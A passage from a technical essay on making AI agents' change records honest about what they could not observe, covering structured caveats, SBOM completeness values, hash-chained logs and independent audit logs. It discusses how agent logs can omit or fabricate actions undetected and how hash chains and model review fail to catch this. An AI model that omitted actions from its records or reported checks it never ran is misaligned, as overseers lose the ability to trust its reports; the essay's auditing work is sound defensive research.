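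Letting the trained models look up the rules helped two of the three. One rose from 10% to 29% and another from 11% to 22%, while the third stayed at about 12%. Nair and colleagues attribute the weaker results to unreliable tool use in models of this size.

Learning in advance can help when the rules are hidden. On *World of Workflows*, which uses ServiceNow's standard tables, training raised the smaller models' scores by about 10 percentage points without access to the rules. Knowing how ServiceNow usually behaves can help an agent decide where to look, but it isn't enough to establish what a particular company's rules do today.

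Reading the rules helped less on *World of Workflows* than on CascadeBench. For a single action, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 32% to 44%, but left Gemini 3 Pro's at about 37%. Scores also fell when a model had to predict a sequence of actions, because each prediction built on earlier ones. By the fifth action, the best discovery agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, scored 20%, while the same model without discovery scored 11%. An agent that changes 12 tasks should therefore read the affected records as it goes, instead of predicting all the effects at the start.

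Discovery also depends on permission. Nair and colleagues note that a discovery agent whose account can't read the rules has no advantage over a model without the rules. On CascadeBench, that would mean a score of about 10%. The record should then state that the agent was not permitted to read the rules, and leave out any list of predicted effects that might look like the result of a search.

### Searching for hidden rules by experiment

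An agent can sometimes infer a rule it can't find by making a change and observing what happens. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* describes E-Ledger, a harness that keeps a ledger of hidden rules, and WorldAbduct, a method for discovering them.

WorldAbduct begins with a finished task. One agent looks for a field that matters to a company policy and may have changed without a visible cause. Suppose that during the task, another agent created an article, changed its author's department and then had to clear a warning flag before publishing it. No tool response had mentioned the flag. Either creating the article or changing the department might have set it, so WorldAbduct treats both as possible causes.

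A second agent then tests the possible causes in a sandbox, a separate copy of the system where mistakes do no harm. It creates new records, reads the field, performs one of the suspected actions and reads the field again. It can take up to 50 actions and revise its hypothesis up to three times. If the evidence supports a rule, the harness adds the rule and the conditions under which it applies to its ledger. Otherwise, the question remains unresolved.

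#### The $10,000 threshold

In one task, an agent registered six pieces of equipment at specified costs. The tool returned a success message each time, but the message didn't include the cost. An automated evaluator later reported that one item's cost was $12,575 instead of $10,500, and mentioned no problem with the other five, which cost between $5,000 and $9,000.

The evaluator stopped at the first error and never checked the other items. The agent reviewing the task took the lack of reported errors in those items as evidence that their costs were correct, so it inferred that the system might raise any cost above $10,000.

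In the sandbox, a second agent registered one item at $9,000 and another at $10,000. The system stored them as $10,850 and $12,000, which ruled out the threshold. All the results fit the same formula:

stored cost = 1.15 × submitted cost + 500

More tests confirmed the formula for costs from $5,000 to $20,000 and for several kinds of equipment. They also showed that if an agent corrected the cost afterwards, the correction persisted.

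During these tests, the agent searched the platform's table of scripts for a rule that changed costs. The search returned nothing, even though the agent had already seen the system change five costs. If it had relied on that search alone, it might have recorded that no rule affected the cost. An accurate entry would have been: "The agent found no cost rule in the script table. It did not read the stored cost."

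#### How well the search worked

Across four models, WorldAbduct launched 64 checks. It accepted 50 hypotheses as first proposed and eight after revision, and left six unresolved. The researchers compared the 54 rules in the final ledgers with the benchmark's hidden workflows. They judged 49 fully correct and five partly correct, and found none that were wrong about the effect itself. In the partly correct rules, the agent had usually found the right effect but set its conditions too narrowly or too broadly.

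The tests seem to have been worthwhile. When the researchers skipped them and added untested hypotheses to the ledger, the share of tasks that one model completed without breaking a policy fell from 75% to 65%. But that is a difference of only two tasks out of 20, and they ran each configuration once.

The method may be impractical for ordinary work. Each check took an average of 13 to 19 interactions, depending on the model. During this stage, the agents could inspect the system's underlying data, which an agent with an ordinary account often can't do. In the tracker case, changing a live task as an experiment might send real notifications. A sandbox would avoid that, but if it weren't connected to the billing program, the experiment wouldn't show the effect the manager cares about.

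### Why readable rules leave some outcomes uncertain

The task is difficult partly because the model must work through a long chain of rules. Nair and colleagues examined two CascadeBench examples in detail, including the invoice. The model had all the relevant rules and identified 75% to 85% of the changes made by the first two rules in the chain, but only 4% to 11% of those made by later rules.

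The model often failed to predict that a rule would create a new record, which could account for 7 to 12 changes. It also tended to assume that a rule would change only one record in each table. When a rule updated every item on an invoice, the model predicted a change to one item at most. Two examples are too few to show how common these errors are, but both suggest that an agent's predictions are least complete for the effects furthest from its action. When a rule updates many records, the caveat should cover the whole group: "This rule updates every item on the invoice. The agent checked one."

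Other outcomes depend on details that the rules don't contain. ServiceNow runs some rules before it saves a change, some afterwards and some in the background. If two rules write different values to the same field, the final value may depend on which one runs last. Background rules can finish at different times, so the same action could have different results on different days.

Administrators can also change a rule after the agent reads it, so an agent that reads the rules at 10:02 and moves the dates at 10:15 may be relying on an outdated description. Reading the rules again after moving the dates would reduce that uncertainty.

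Rereading the affected field also helps, although a background rule may not have finished. Suppose two of the tracker's rules set the priority of task 7, and one runs in the background. The agent could write: "Task 7 had high priority at 10:18. A background rule may still change it to medium." The manager then knows which field to check and what to look for.

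## Recording a blind spot as structured data

A caveat written as a sentence works well for a manager who reads it soon after the change, but less well for a program or for someone who opens task 7 a month later and wants to know whether any caveat applies. Splitting the caveat into fields makes it searchable, and an empty field shows the writer what is missing.

This is a full entry for the tracker's connections, which the agent's account cannot list:

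| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Changed object | Due dates of tasks 1 to 12, changed at 10:15 |
| Possible effect | Programs connected to the tracker may have received the new dates and acted on them. |
| Reason not observed | No permission. The agent's account cannot list webhooks. |
| Checks made | The agent requested the list of webhooks. The tracker refused. |
| Time of checking | 10:16 |
| Period covered | From 10:15 until at least 17:16, when the tracker may make its last retry |
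| Probability and its basis | No estimate. The agent has no data on this workspace's connections. |
| Possible harm | A program that bills or orders by due date could issue documents that moving the dates back would not cancel. |
| Who could resolve it, and how | A workspace administrator can open the list of webhooks and ask the owner of each program that receives task changes. |

The period assumes that Linear follows its retry schedule, with the last attempt about seven hours after the change. Most of the period therefore falls after the record closed at 10:20.

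One entry can cover all 12 tasks and any number of programs, because the reason and remedy are the same for each. The five emails need a separate entry, since a tracker administrator can't find out what the recipients did.

### What a missing field would cost

If the entry didn't name the changed object, no program could display the entry beside task 7. A colleague who later wanted to move only that task back would have to read every caveat in the record to find the relevant one.

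Without the reason, the manager couldn't tell whether the tracker had refused a request or the agent had never made one. A refusal needs an administrator's attention, but the agent can make a forgotten request itself. If the reason is a fixed code, such as `no_permission`, a program can collect every entry with that code and send the administrator a single request. The list of checks keeps the manager from assuming that the agent searched more widely than it did.

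The period covered and the time of checking should be separate fields. Suppose the billing program is offline at 10:15, and an administrator looks at its deliveries at 10:30, finds only failed messages, and concludes that the program never received the new dates. At 11:16 the tracker tries again and succeeds. The administrator would have known to look again later if the record had included the period covered. The time of checking matters most when a check finds nothing. If an agent reads a full list at 10:16 and finds no connected programs, the result is not evidence about a program that somebody connects at 11:00.

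A probability is hard to use unless the record includes its basis. A figure of 30% might be calculated from the billing program's import log, if 6 of the last 20 schedule changes reached the program, or it might be a model's guess based on project trackers in general. A program that sorts caveats by probability would treat the two alike. The tracker entry omits the probability, which is better than including an invented one.

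The agent doesn't know which programs are connected, so it can only describe the harm that could follow if certain ones were. That description still distinguishes this caveat from one about a chat channel, which would help anyone choosing which caveats to show the manager. The last field saves the manager from working out whom to ask.

### "Known unknowns" in software bills of materials

A software bill of materials is an inventory of the components in a piece of software, including components inside other components. When somebody discovers a security flaw in a library, a company can search its inventories for that library. If the search finds nothing, the company still needs to know whether the software lacks the library or whether the inventory's author didn't look that far.

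*The Minimum Elements*, published in 2021 by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, required inventory authors to identify such "known unknowns". They had to distinguish a component with no further dependencies from one whose dependencies were unknown. Readers were to assume that the data was incomplete unless the author stated otherwise. In Reiter's terms, the inventory was open-world by default, and an author could mark part of it as closed-world.

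The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and 17 partner organisations replaced that text in July 2026. Their *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* explains that organisations had found "known unknowns" ambiguous. It asks SBOM authors to state whether they don't know a missing item or are withholding it. It also recommends a way for recipients to ask about security information that the author has removed.

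An agent's record needs the same distinction. If the agent has seen a webhook's address but leaves it out because it contains a password, the manager can ask whoever runs the agent. If the agent never saw the address, asking that person won't help.

In 2021, an inventory had to list at least the top-level components. In the new text, CISA asks for all components, so that recipients can conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect them if the flawed component isn't listed. CISA justifies the change by saying that the tools have improved. An agent with an ordinary account has no comparable tool for finding connected programs, so its record is better suited to the 2021 default, which is to treat a list as incomplete unless the writer has grounds for calling it complete.

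#### Completeness values in CycloneDX and SPDX

CycloneDX and SPDX are the two most widely used formats for these inventories. CycloneDX lets an author attach a completeness value to part of an inventory. Documentation on MetaCPAN, a directory of code written in Perl, defines several of the values and includes one for authors who specify nothing. The tracker record could use them like this:

| CycloneDX value | What it would mean in the tracker record |
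|---|---|
| Complete | The record lists every edit the agent made. |
| Incomplete | The record lists some connected programs, and the agent knows there are others. |
| Incomplete, first-party only | The record lists the company's own programs but leaves out those of other firms. |
| Incomplete, third-party only | The record lists other firms' programs but leaves out the company's own. |
| Unknown | The agent tried to list the programs and can't tell whether it found them all. |
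| Not specified | The record makes no claim about completeness. |

An example inventory in CycloneDX's *Component Assembly Compositions* marks the parts of one library "complete" and those of another, Acme Library, "unknown". The inventory lists no parts for Acme Library, and without the "unknown" value, a reader could easily conclude that the library has none.

A completeness value applies only to the part the author names. MetaCPAN's *SBOM::CycloneDX::Composition* specifies that the value does not extend to parts nested inside that part. An agent that has read all of a project's automation rules could therefore mark the list of rules "complete", but it would need a separate value for the programs those rules call.

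SPDX (2024) has an optional field for recording the completeness of a relationship between two items, such as one component's dependence on another. The field is still optional in the draft of SPDX 3.1. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* also makes the completeness section of a CycloneDX file optional. A file can therefore follow either standard without indicating how complete it is.

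In version 2 of SPDX, an author can write `NONE` in place of a related component to state that there isn't one, or `NOASSERTION` to make no claim about whether there is one.

### Completeness for part of a table

Database researchers studied partly complete records decades before these formats existed. *Integrity = Validity + Completeness* (Motro, 1989) separates two requirements, that a database contain nothing false and that it contain everything true. "Integrity" here includes both, so it means more than that nobody altered the entries. Motro proposed recording which parts of a database meet the requirements, so that a system could show users how far to rely on an answer. *Obtaining Complete Answers from Incomplete Databases* (Levy, 1996) examines when statements about parts of a database guarantee a complete answer to a query.

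Suppose an administrator gives the agent the full list of programs connected to a project called Website. For another project, Warehouse, the agent has only what a colleague remembers.

| Project | Program that receives its due dates |
|---|---|
| Website | Billing |
| Website | Chat |
| Warehouse | Calendar |

The agent adds a completeness statement: "This table has every row for Website." It makes no such claim about Warehouse. The manager then asks three questions:

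1. Which programs receive due dates from Website? The table gives Billing and Chat, and that answer is complete.
2. Which programs receive due dates from either project? The table gives Billing, Chat and Calendar. All three are correct, but there may be others.
3. Which programs receive due dates from Website but not from Warehouse? The table gives Billing and Chat. If the colleague forgot that Warehouse also feeds Billing, then Billing is a wrong answer.

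The third question shows that a gap in the record can make an answer false as well as incomplete. Any question containing "not" or "only" has this risk.

Levy's approach amounts to testing whether the rows that might be missing could change the answer. Let D be the agent's table and D* the table it would have if nothing were missing. The completeness statement guarantees that every row in D* but not in D concerns Warehouse. The answer to a query Q is complete if

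Q(D) = Q(D*)

for every D* that fits this guarantee. Adding the row "Warehouse, Payroll" would change the answer to the second question, and adding "Warehouse, Billing" would change the answer to the third. No Warehouse row can change the answer to the first.

A coverage statement in this form would let a program answer the manager directly. The program could return "no" when asked whether Calendar receives Website's dates, and "not known" when asked whether Billing receives Warehouse's dates. If the coverage statement were only a paragraph at the top of the record, the program would have to interpret the prose before it could treat the two missing rows differently.

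### Khare's labels for agent traces

Completeness values describe how full a list is, but a reader may also want to know where a particular item came from. Khare's *A trace is not evidence if you don't know what it missed* proposes seven labels for an item's origin. Khare built AgentTrace, an open-source tool that records coding agents' sessions. Each of its recording methods captures only the events that pass through it, so a command that runs elsewhere may leave no entry.

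| Label | Khare's meaning | Example from the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | The recorder received the event. | The tracker's reply to the change to task 7 |
| Inferred | The system worked it out from other events. | The recipients have the new schedule |
| Missing | An expected event is absent. | The mail server's reply about the fifth email |
| Truncated | The recorder kept only part of the data. | The first 50 results of a search |
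| Redacted | Somebody or some program removed the data before storage or sharing. | The recipients' addresses |
| Reconstructed | The system rebuilt a likely sequence later. | The order of the 12 edits, pieced together from the tracker's history |
| Unknown | The available data cannot answer the question. | Whether another program received the dates |

Khare's example is the line "Test suite passed." The recorder may have captured the command and its exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. It may instead have taken the claim from the agent's summary, or inferred success because the session continued. The output may also have been cut short. The line looks the same in each case, and Khare wants the interface to show the difference.

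Sometimes an item needs two labels. If the recorder captures an email request and then removes the addresses, the request is both observed and redacted. A manager needs the first label to know that the request happened and the second to know that somebody might be able to supply the addresses. A format that allows only one label per item would lose one of these facts.

A recorder can label an event "missing" only if that event was expected. A mail server normally replies to a request, so a recorder can detect when the reply doesn't arrive. No event is expected from the colleague's nightly script, so that unlisted gap would get no label.

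Estimates also need labels. When a model's provider doesn't report how much text the model processed, AgentTrace estimates the session's cost from the length of the text. According to its design notes, the estimate can be wrong by 30 to 50 percent and is unsuitable for billing. Like that warning, the probability field in a caveat shows the reader whether a number was measured.

Khare also discusses a proposal to rate a whole session as healthy, partial, unknown or invalid. A manager with thirty sessions to review could use the ratings to decide where to start. But "partial" could refer to a missing line of output or to an unreadable list of webhooks, so a rating can't replace the individual entries. Khare doesn't test whether the ratings help readers.

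### Limits stated in a manual or beside the change

Agent products already disclose many blind spots, but often only in their manuals. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves copies of files before each user prompt so that the user can later return to one of these checkpoints. Anthropic documents several kinds of change that the checkpoints miss:

- changes that shell commands make to files
- most edits by subagents, which are additional agents that the main one starts
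- edits by people or other sessions, unless they happen to affect the same files.

Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, adds that returning to a checkpoint does not undo creating, moving or deleting directories. Checkpoints do not cover remote files either.

Suppose an agent uses its editing tool to change `schedule.txt`, then runs a shell command that rewrites `invoices.csv`. If the user restores the earlier checkpoint, the old schedule comes back but the new invoices stay. The manual covers this case, but that helps only a user who has read the passage and knows the agent ran a command.

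The menu for restoring files shows the option to restore code only if the selected checkpoint has tracked changes to undo. If a shell command made the only change, the option doesn't appear, and a user might reasonably conclude that no files changed.

Claude Code reports another limit during the restore it affects, so the user doesn't have to remember it from the manual. It can't restore symbolic or hard links, which are files that share their contents with another location. When it skips such files, it displays "Restored the code, but skipped N files". The warning gives the number of files but not their names. To get the names, the user has to turn on a debug log before restoring.

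Other products put limits in their manuals. According to their documentation, Roo Code's checkpoints leave out changes made outside its tasks, and Kiro doesn't track files outside the working directory. Sazabi's agent investigates faults by searching a company's logs. Its manual, *Confidence & limits*, lists four kinds of gap: expired logs, delays before new logs become searchable, sources that send only a sample, and events that nobody logged. Someone reading a particular answer needs to know which of these affected it. Sazabi says that when the agent is unsure, it reports what it did and did not find, and that users can inspect its queries. That helps, but a query that finds nothing looks the same whether the event never happened or the source never logged it.

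A harness could convert some of these general limits into caveats automatically. Claude Code's harness runs the shell commands, so it could write, "The agent ran a command at 10:12. Returning to a checkpoint will not undo any file changes the command made." The caveat would appear only in sessions where the agent ran a command. Many commands only read files, though, so attaching the caveat to all of them would produce many false alarms. The harness could name the local files that changed by comparing the project's files before and after each command.

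Khare argues that missing data should appear "next to the events, not in a footnote". This seems right when a single event, such as a shell command, triggers the limit. A limit that applies to every session may be better in the manual, with a short reference in the coverage statement.

### When "unknown" becomes the default

A hurried writer could fill in a nine-field format by entering "unknown" in every field. The record would pass a check for empty fields but give the manager almost no information. Software can also enter such values automatically. Black Duck's *CycloneDX Data Fields* describes a tool that sets a component's version to "Unknown" when it has no version information. In *cdx 15.Composition*, the documentation of a code library for CycloneDX, the completeness field defaults to `NOT_SPECIFIED`, so a developer can leave it there without considering completeness.

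These defaults differ in how much they mislead. "Not specified" makes no claim. In a CycloneDX completeness field, "unknown" usually means that someone did their best to reach a conclusion and couldn't. If software inserted that value automatically, readers would wrongly assume that the author had looked. In specification text for SPDX 3 published by OMG, a standards body, `NOASSERTION` can mean either that the author tried and failed to determine a value or that the author never tried.

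A caveat format can reduce the problem by making each value depend on evidence.

| Value | What the entry must also contain |
|---|---|
| Not specified | Nothing. The software uses this value until somebody replaces it. |
| Not checked | Why the writer did not look |
| Not permitted | The request, the account and the refusal |
| Unknown | The check and why it was inconclusive |
| Withheld | Whom the reader can ask |

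If an agent enters "unknown" for the tracker's connections but lists no check, the software can reject the entry and require "not checked" instead. CISA similarly says authors should mark a component's digital fingerprint as unknown if they don't have access to the executable file, and its version as unknown if the producer didn't provide one. Readers can then tell why either value is missing.

The harness can also fill in fields from its log, including the changed object, the time of checking and the refused request. The model then fills in only the fields that require judgement, such as the possible harm and who could resolve the uncertainty. The probability should stay optional, because requiring it would encourage the model to make up a number.

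These rules can't force a model to answer carefully. A model could still report a check it never ran, although the software could look for that check in the log of tool calls. The model could also write the same vague harm in every entry, which no format would prevent. The objection is a good reason to require few fields and choose the defaults carefully. NTIA's default of "incomplete" at least errs in the safer direction. A manager who sees it may ask an administrator about a connection that doesn't exist, but that is less trouble than moving the dates back after the invoices have gone out.

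## Checking how much a record leaves out

An agent can mark its list of tracker edits "complete", but the manager needs a reason to believe it. A program can check that every entry has the right fields and that nobody has altered one, but these checks can't detect an edit that was never logged.

### What hashes and signatures protect

A hash is a short value that a program calculates from data, and almost any change to the data changes the hash. In a hash chain, each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 2, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 3. A digital signature adds evidence of who wrote the entries.

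Like a signature, a hash chain stays valid even if an action was never logged. If the harness logs only four of the agent's five emails, it builds the chain from those four entries, so every hash matches.

A hash chain can also remain valid after entries are deleted from its end. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening genome designs made with AI agents, points out that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If someone cuts the last two entries from a log of five, the result looks like a complete log of three. To detect the cut, a checker needs the number of entries and the latest hash from a source outside the log. Without an outside copy of the hash, whoever controls the log could also rewrite the entries and recalculate the whole chain undetected.

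*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that regularly posts a hash of its log to a public blockchain. In the paper's tests, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. The paper explicitly excludes completeness from the recorder's goals. The recorder protects the events it receives, but something else has to ensure that it receives them all.

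### A valid chain over a false log

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the harness itself writes a false log. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding tool, and altered what aider wrote during 28 runs. In 14 runs the log left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it contained a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification all 28 times because aider calculated the hashes after the text had been altered. A second log, which the researchers kept outside the harness, exposed all 28 changes.

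The researchers describe this as their easiest test, since they knew in advance what was false. Their second log also revealed a fault they had not planted. The harness SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. If a model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. It treats some calls with invalid arguments the same way. With one model, the saved records were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. SWE-agent had rejected these calls, so the omission probably hid no changes to files, but a reader could not have told from the records that anything was missing.

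Reading a record more closely doesn't reliably show whether it leaves something out. Dai and colleagues asked two models whether each aider record was a faithful account of its run, and neither could tell records with an omitted reply from honest ones. The first model called 7 of the 14 records with an omitted reply unfaithful, along with 5 of 13 honest records. The second called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 honest records.

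### What makes a claim auditable

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites the 28 aider runs in its argument that integrity does not give completeness. It calls a claim auditable when somebody has specified four things before reading the evidence. For the tracker record, they might be:

| Element | Tracker example |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Version 1 of a rule that every edit by the agent must have an entry in the change record |
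| Actions and period | The agent's edits in the tracker between 10:00 and 10:20 |
| Obtainable records and their writers | The change record, from the agent, and the edit history, from the tracker |
| Decision rule | The claim holds if the edit history is complete and each of the agent's edits in it has a matching entry. |

The claim "our agent is safe" doesn't meet this definition because it names no policy, period or records. Similarly, the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging of events, but it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

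An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim. The claim is *supported* if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each action met the policy. It is *contradicted* if the records establish at least one violation. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor should name the record that would have settled it.

The paper uses the example of an invented firm that claims "a person approves every external email". The narrower, auditable version is that for every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026, a signed-in person approved the recipient and attachment beforehand. The agent keeps one log, an authorization server keeps a log of approvals, and the mail gateway keeps a log of deliveries.

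| What the auditor finds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's configuration | Undecidable, because it shows what the agent could send and not what it sent |
| One email on which all three logs agree | That email met the policy, but the claim still depends on the others. |
| An email with a confirmation in the agent's chat window but no approval on the server | Contradicted, provided the server's log is complete |
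| An email from an hour for which the server's log is lost | Undecidable for that email |
| Three emails in a signed agent log, four at the gateway | Undecidable for the fourth email, because a person may have used the same account |

The server log was lost, so a person may have given the approval even though it is missing from every surviving record. The paper would report the lost log as a failure of record-keeping and leave open whether the agent broke the policy.

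#### Why the agent's own log can't support the claim

Suppose the agent's log contains two approved emails, a and b. In one possible history, the agent sent only those. In another, it also sent a third email, c, without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so any rule that uses only the log must give both the same verdict. Since "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

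Signing the log doesn't help tell the two histories apart, because the signatures are identical too. A gateway log does help, because it includes c only in the second history.

The claim that an agent sent no unapproved emails is much easier to contradict than to support. One authenticated email can be enough to contradict it if the approval log is complete and shows no approval for that email. Supporting the claim requires evidence that would have revealed any unapproved email, wherever it occurred.

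The proof assumes that the gateway accurately records everything that passes through it, and that the agent may omit actions but never invents them. Real gateways can fail, and an agent may have another way to send email. Even when two logs agree, an action may have bypassed both. The paper includes no experiments with agents, so its example illustrates the method without measuring how well auditors would apply it.

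### How auditors state a limited scope

Financial auditors test separately for *occurrence*, whether recorded events happened, and *completeness*, whether the books include every event. To test completeness, they start from an outside source, such as a supplier's confirmation, and look for the matching entry in the books, because checking only the recorded entries would not reveal a missing invoice.

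When auditors can't get the evidence they need, ISA 705, an international auditing standard, gives them two ways to report this. If the possible errors are material but confined to part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which accepts the accounts "except for" the possible effects of those errors. If the possible errors are material and pervasive, the auditor disclaims an opinion on the accounts.

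A change record could follow the same pattern. If the agent can't list the tracker's connections, the record can include an assurance that covers the 12 edits but not their effects on other programs. If the harness lost its log for half the task, the record should include no assurance about the list of edits.

Auditors also need to deal with systems that another company runs. A SOC 2 report covers a service company's controls over matters such as security. If that company rents its servers from a hosting provider, a report using the carve-out method identifies the hosting service but excludes the provider's controls, while a report using the inclusive method covers them too.

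The tracker record could use a carve-out: "The tracker may send due dates to the billing program. This record does not cover the billing program, which the finance team runs." The manager then knows what the record leaves out and who can supply it.

### Measuring coverage

*Auditable Agents* proposes ways to put numbers on a log's gaps. Two of them concern individual actions:

action coverage rate = relevant actions with any entry / relevant actions that occurred

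record fidelity = average share of the necessary fields present, across the actions that have entries

In the tracker case, the agent made 12 edits and sent five emails, for 17 actions. If the log has all 12 edits but only four emails, its action coverage rate is 16/17, or 94%. Now suppose each action needs four fields. The log has all four for every edit but only two for every email. Its fidelity is

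(12 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 16 = 87.5%

A log that contained only "tool called" 17 times would have a coverage rate of 100% and very low fidelity.

The other two measures concern phases of the task, such as a retry or an approval. *Lifecycle phase coverage* is the share of phases that the record shows. *Gap burden* is the amount of activity in the missing phases, measured in steps or time. Both are useful because a log that shows nine of ten phases might be missing one step or a thousand. Suppose a policy check blocks the agent's first email, the agent rewrites it, and a manager approves the new version. A log that shows only the final email makes it look as if the agent sent it without being blocked or needing approval.

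If the log has no approval entry, the reader can't tell whether nobody approved the email or nobody logged the approval. The paper leaves this problem open and suggests that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase may help.

The coverage rate is difficult to calculate because its denominator includes actions that nobody logged. An agent that counted only the actions in its own log would always get 100%. Calculating the rate therefore requires an independent record of the agent's actions, or a test in which every action is already known. The rate also measures only actions, not their consequences, so even 100% would be no evidence about the invoices. The paper gives no guidance on what rate is good enough, which probably depends on what the agent can damage.

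Integrity is a separate measure in this scheme, with four levels from no protection to signed entries. A log could reach the highest level and still have a low coverage rate.

### Sequence numbers, dropped entries and matching

Sequence numbers can reveal missing entries. If a mail gateway numbers each email as it passes and the log contains 1, 2, 3 and 5, the log is missing the fourth email. The numbers have to come from the point where the event happens, because if the log numbers its own entries as it writes them, they will run from 1 to 4 and look complete. Even with the gateway's numbers, a missing last email leaves no gap, so the checker also needs the gateway's final count.

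*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for systems with several agents, places separate witnesses at five points, including tool calls and messages between agents. Each witness numbers the events in its channel, so a missing record leaves a gap in the numbers. The guarantee applies only to channels with a witness, and an action that takes another route leaves no gap.

Logging software can also count the entries it discards, for example when events arrive faster than it can store them. A record might then include the line "The logger discarded three entries between 10:12 and 10:13." The manager would know which minute to investigate but not what the lost entries contained. A count of zero would mean only that the logger discarded nothing it received, so events that never reached it could still be missing.

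Matching against an independent record provides more detail. The checker compares the two lists in both directions, because each direction exposes different errors.

| Result of the comparison | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| In the tracker's history but not in the change record | The agent omitted an edit, or someone else used its account. |
| In the change record but not in the tracker's history | The edit failed, the agent invented it, or the history is incomplete or out of date. |
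| In both, with different dates | One record is wrong, or a rule changed the date. |

Dai and colleagues built their second log from two sources. One recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, and the other recorded which programs ran and which files changed. In one test, they fixed the matching rules before any runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, and the check for invented or rewritten text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

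Matching rules have to allow for harmless mismatches. In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Most of the 37 were flagged because the harness logged the last tool output of a run but never sent it to the model, so that output was missing from the traffic log. After the researchers added exemptions for cases like this, only one unaltered record was still flagged. They wrote some of those exemptions after seeing the records, so the later test is better evidence.

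An outside log also records only what it can observe. In another experiment, the researchers changed a failed test result into a pass before it reached either the model or the record. The traffic log also contained the false result, because that was what the harness had sent. The log of running programs exposed all 11 cases because it included each test's exit code. In the tracker case, a log of this kind would contain the agent's edits but nothing about what the billing program did with them.

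The checker also has to trust whoever runs the second log. The researchers obtained the model provider's own copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched. Records from most deployed agents are harder to check. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

### Estimating what both logs missed

Matching the two logs can't find effects missing from both, but the overlap between the logs can help estimate how many such effects there are. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. Researchers catch and tag some animals, release them, and later catch another group. If half of the second group have tags, the researchers infer that they tagged about half the population the first time. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains that the same method works with lists of patients,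 because an identifying detail that appears on both lists takes the place of a tag.

Suppose log A contains 40 effects, log B contains 50, and 32 appear in both.

| | In log B | Not in log B |
|---|---|---|
| In log A | 32 | 8 |
| Not in log A | 18 | Unknown |

Together the logs show 58 different effects. Log A caught 32 of the 50 effects in log B, or 64%. If it also caught 64% of all effects, its 40 entries are 64% of the total:

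total = 40 × 50 / 32 = 62.5

That leaves an estimated 4.5 effects that neither log caught.

*Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a slightly different version, Chapman's formula, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. For logs A and B, it gives 41 × 51 / 33 − 1, or 62.4. The study then calculates each source's coverage by dividing its number of cases by the estimated total. With a total of 62.5, log A's coverage is 64% and log B's is 80%.

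#### Why shared blind spots make the estimate too low

The calculation assumes that the logs are independent, meaning that an effect recorded in one is no more or less likely to appear in the other. Two logs of the same agent often violate this assumption, because both tend to include obvious effects and omit obscure ones.

Suppose 100 effects really occurred, half of them easy to log and half of them hard. Each log catches 80% of the easy effects and 20% of the hard ones. Each log then contains 50 effects, 34 appear in both, and together they show 66. The formula gives

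50 × 50 / 34 = 73.5

The estimate is that seven or eight effects are missing, but the true number is 34. The logs overlap heavily mainly because they catch the same kinds of effect, which makes them look more thorough than they are.

Effects that neither log could ever record don't change the estimate. If the five recipients made 30 phone calls about the new dates, the counts in the first example would still be 40, 50 and 32, and the estimate would still be 62.5.

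Two sources of disease statistics can miss the same cases. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* reviews studies that compared hospital data with death certificates, mandatory case reports and other sources. The doctors who code diagnoses for the hospital data often have to report them to the other source too, so a case they miss in one is likely to be missing from both. The review recommends using at least three sources, because researchers can't assess whether two are independent without a third, but it found only one study that had used three.

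Comparing an agent's change record with its harness's log is an especially poor way to check for omissions if the agent wrote the record from the log. Comparing the record with the tracker's edit history would be better, although the history couldn't show phone calls either.

The estimate can also be too high. If one log covers only the tracker and the other only email, they will have no effects in common. With 40 and 50 entries, Chapman's formula then gives a meaningless total of 2,090. Poor matching also raises the estimate, but by less. If the checker fails to recognise four of the 32 shared effects, the simple formula gives 71.4 instead of 62.5.

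An accurate caveat would therefore read, "Two logs show 58 effects. Their overlap suggests four or five more, not counting effects that neither log could record." The manager still wouldn't know what the missing effects are, but would have a reason to look for them before moving the dates back.

### The missing Microsoft 365 Copilot entries

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can open and summarise a company's files. Microsoft tells administrators in its documentation that the audit system logs Copilot interactions automatically, with no extra setup if auditing is enabled. An administrator could reasonably conclude that if a file has no log entry, Copilot never opened it.

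In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio found that Copilot's audit log didn't always record when Copilot opened a file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes his simple test. The log showed that Copilot had opened a file when he asked for a summary, but it was empty when he asked Copilot to summarise the file without linking to it. He found the gap by accident while testing a product that relied on the log, so he argues that ordinary users could have triggered it too.

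Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the fault slightly differently, as an audit event that lacked the file's name. That is a failure of fidelity rather than coverage, but an investigator who searched the log for a particular file would have found nothing in either case.

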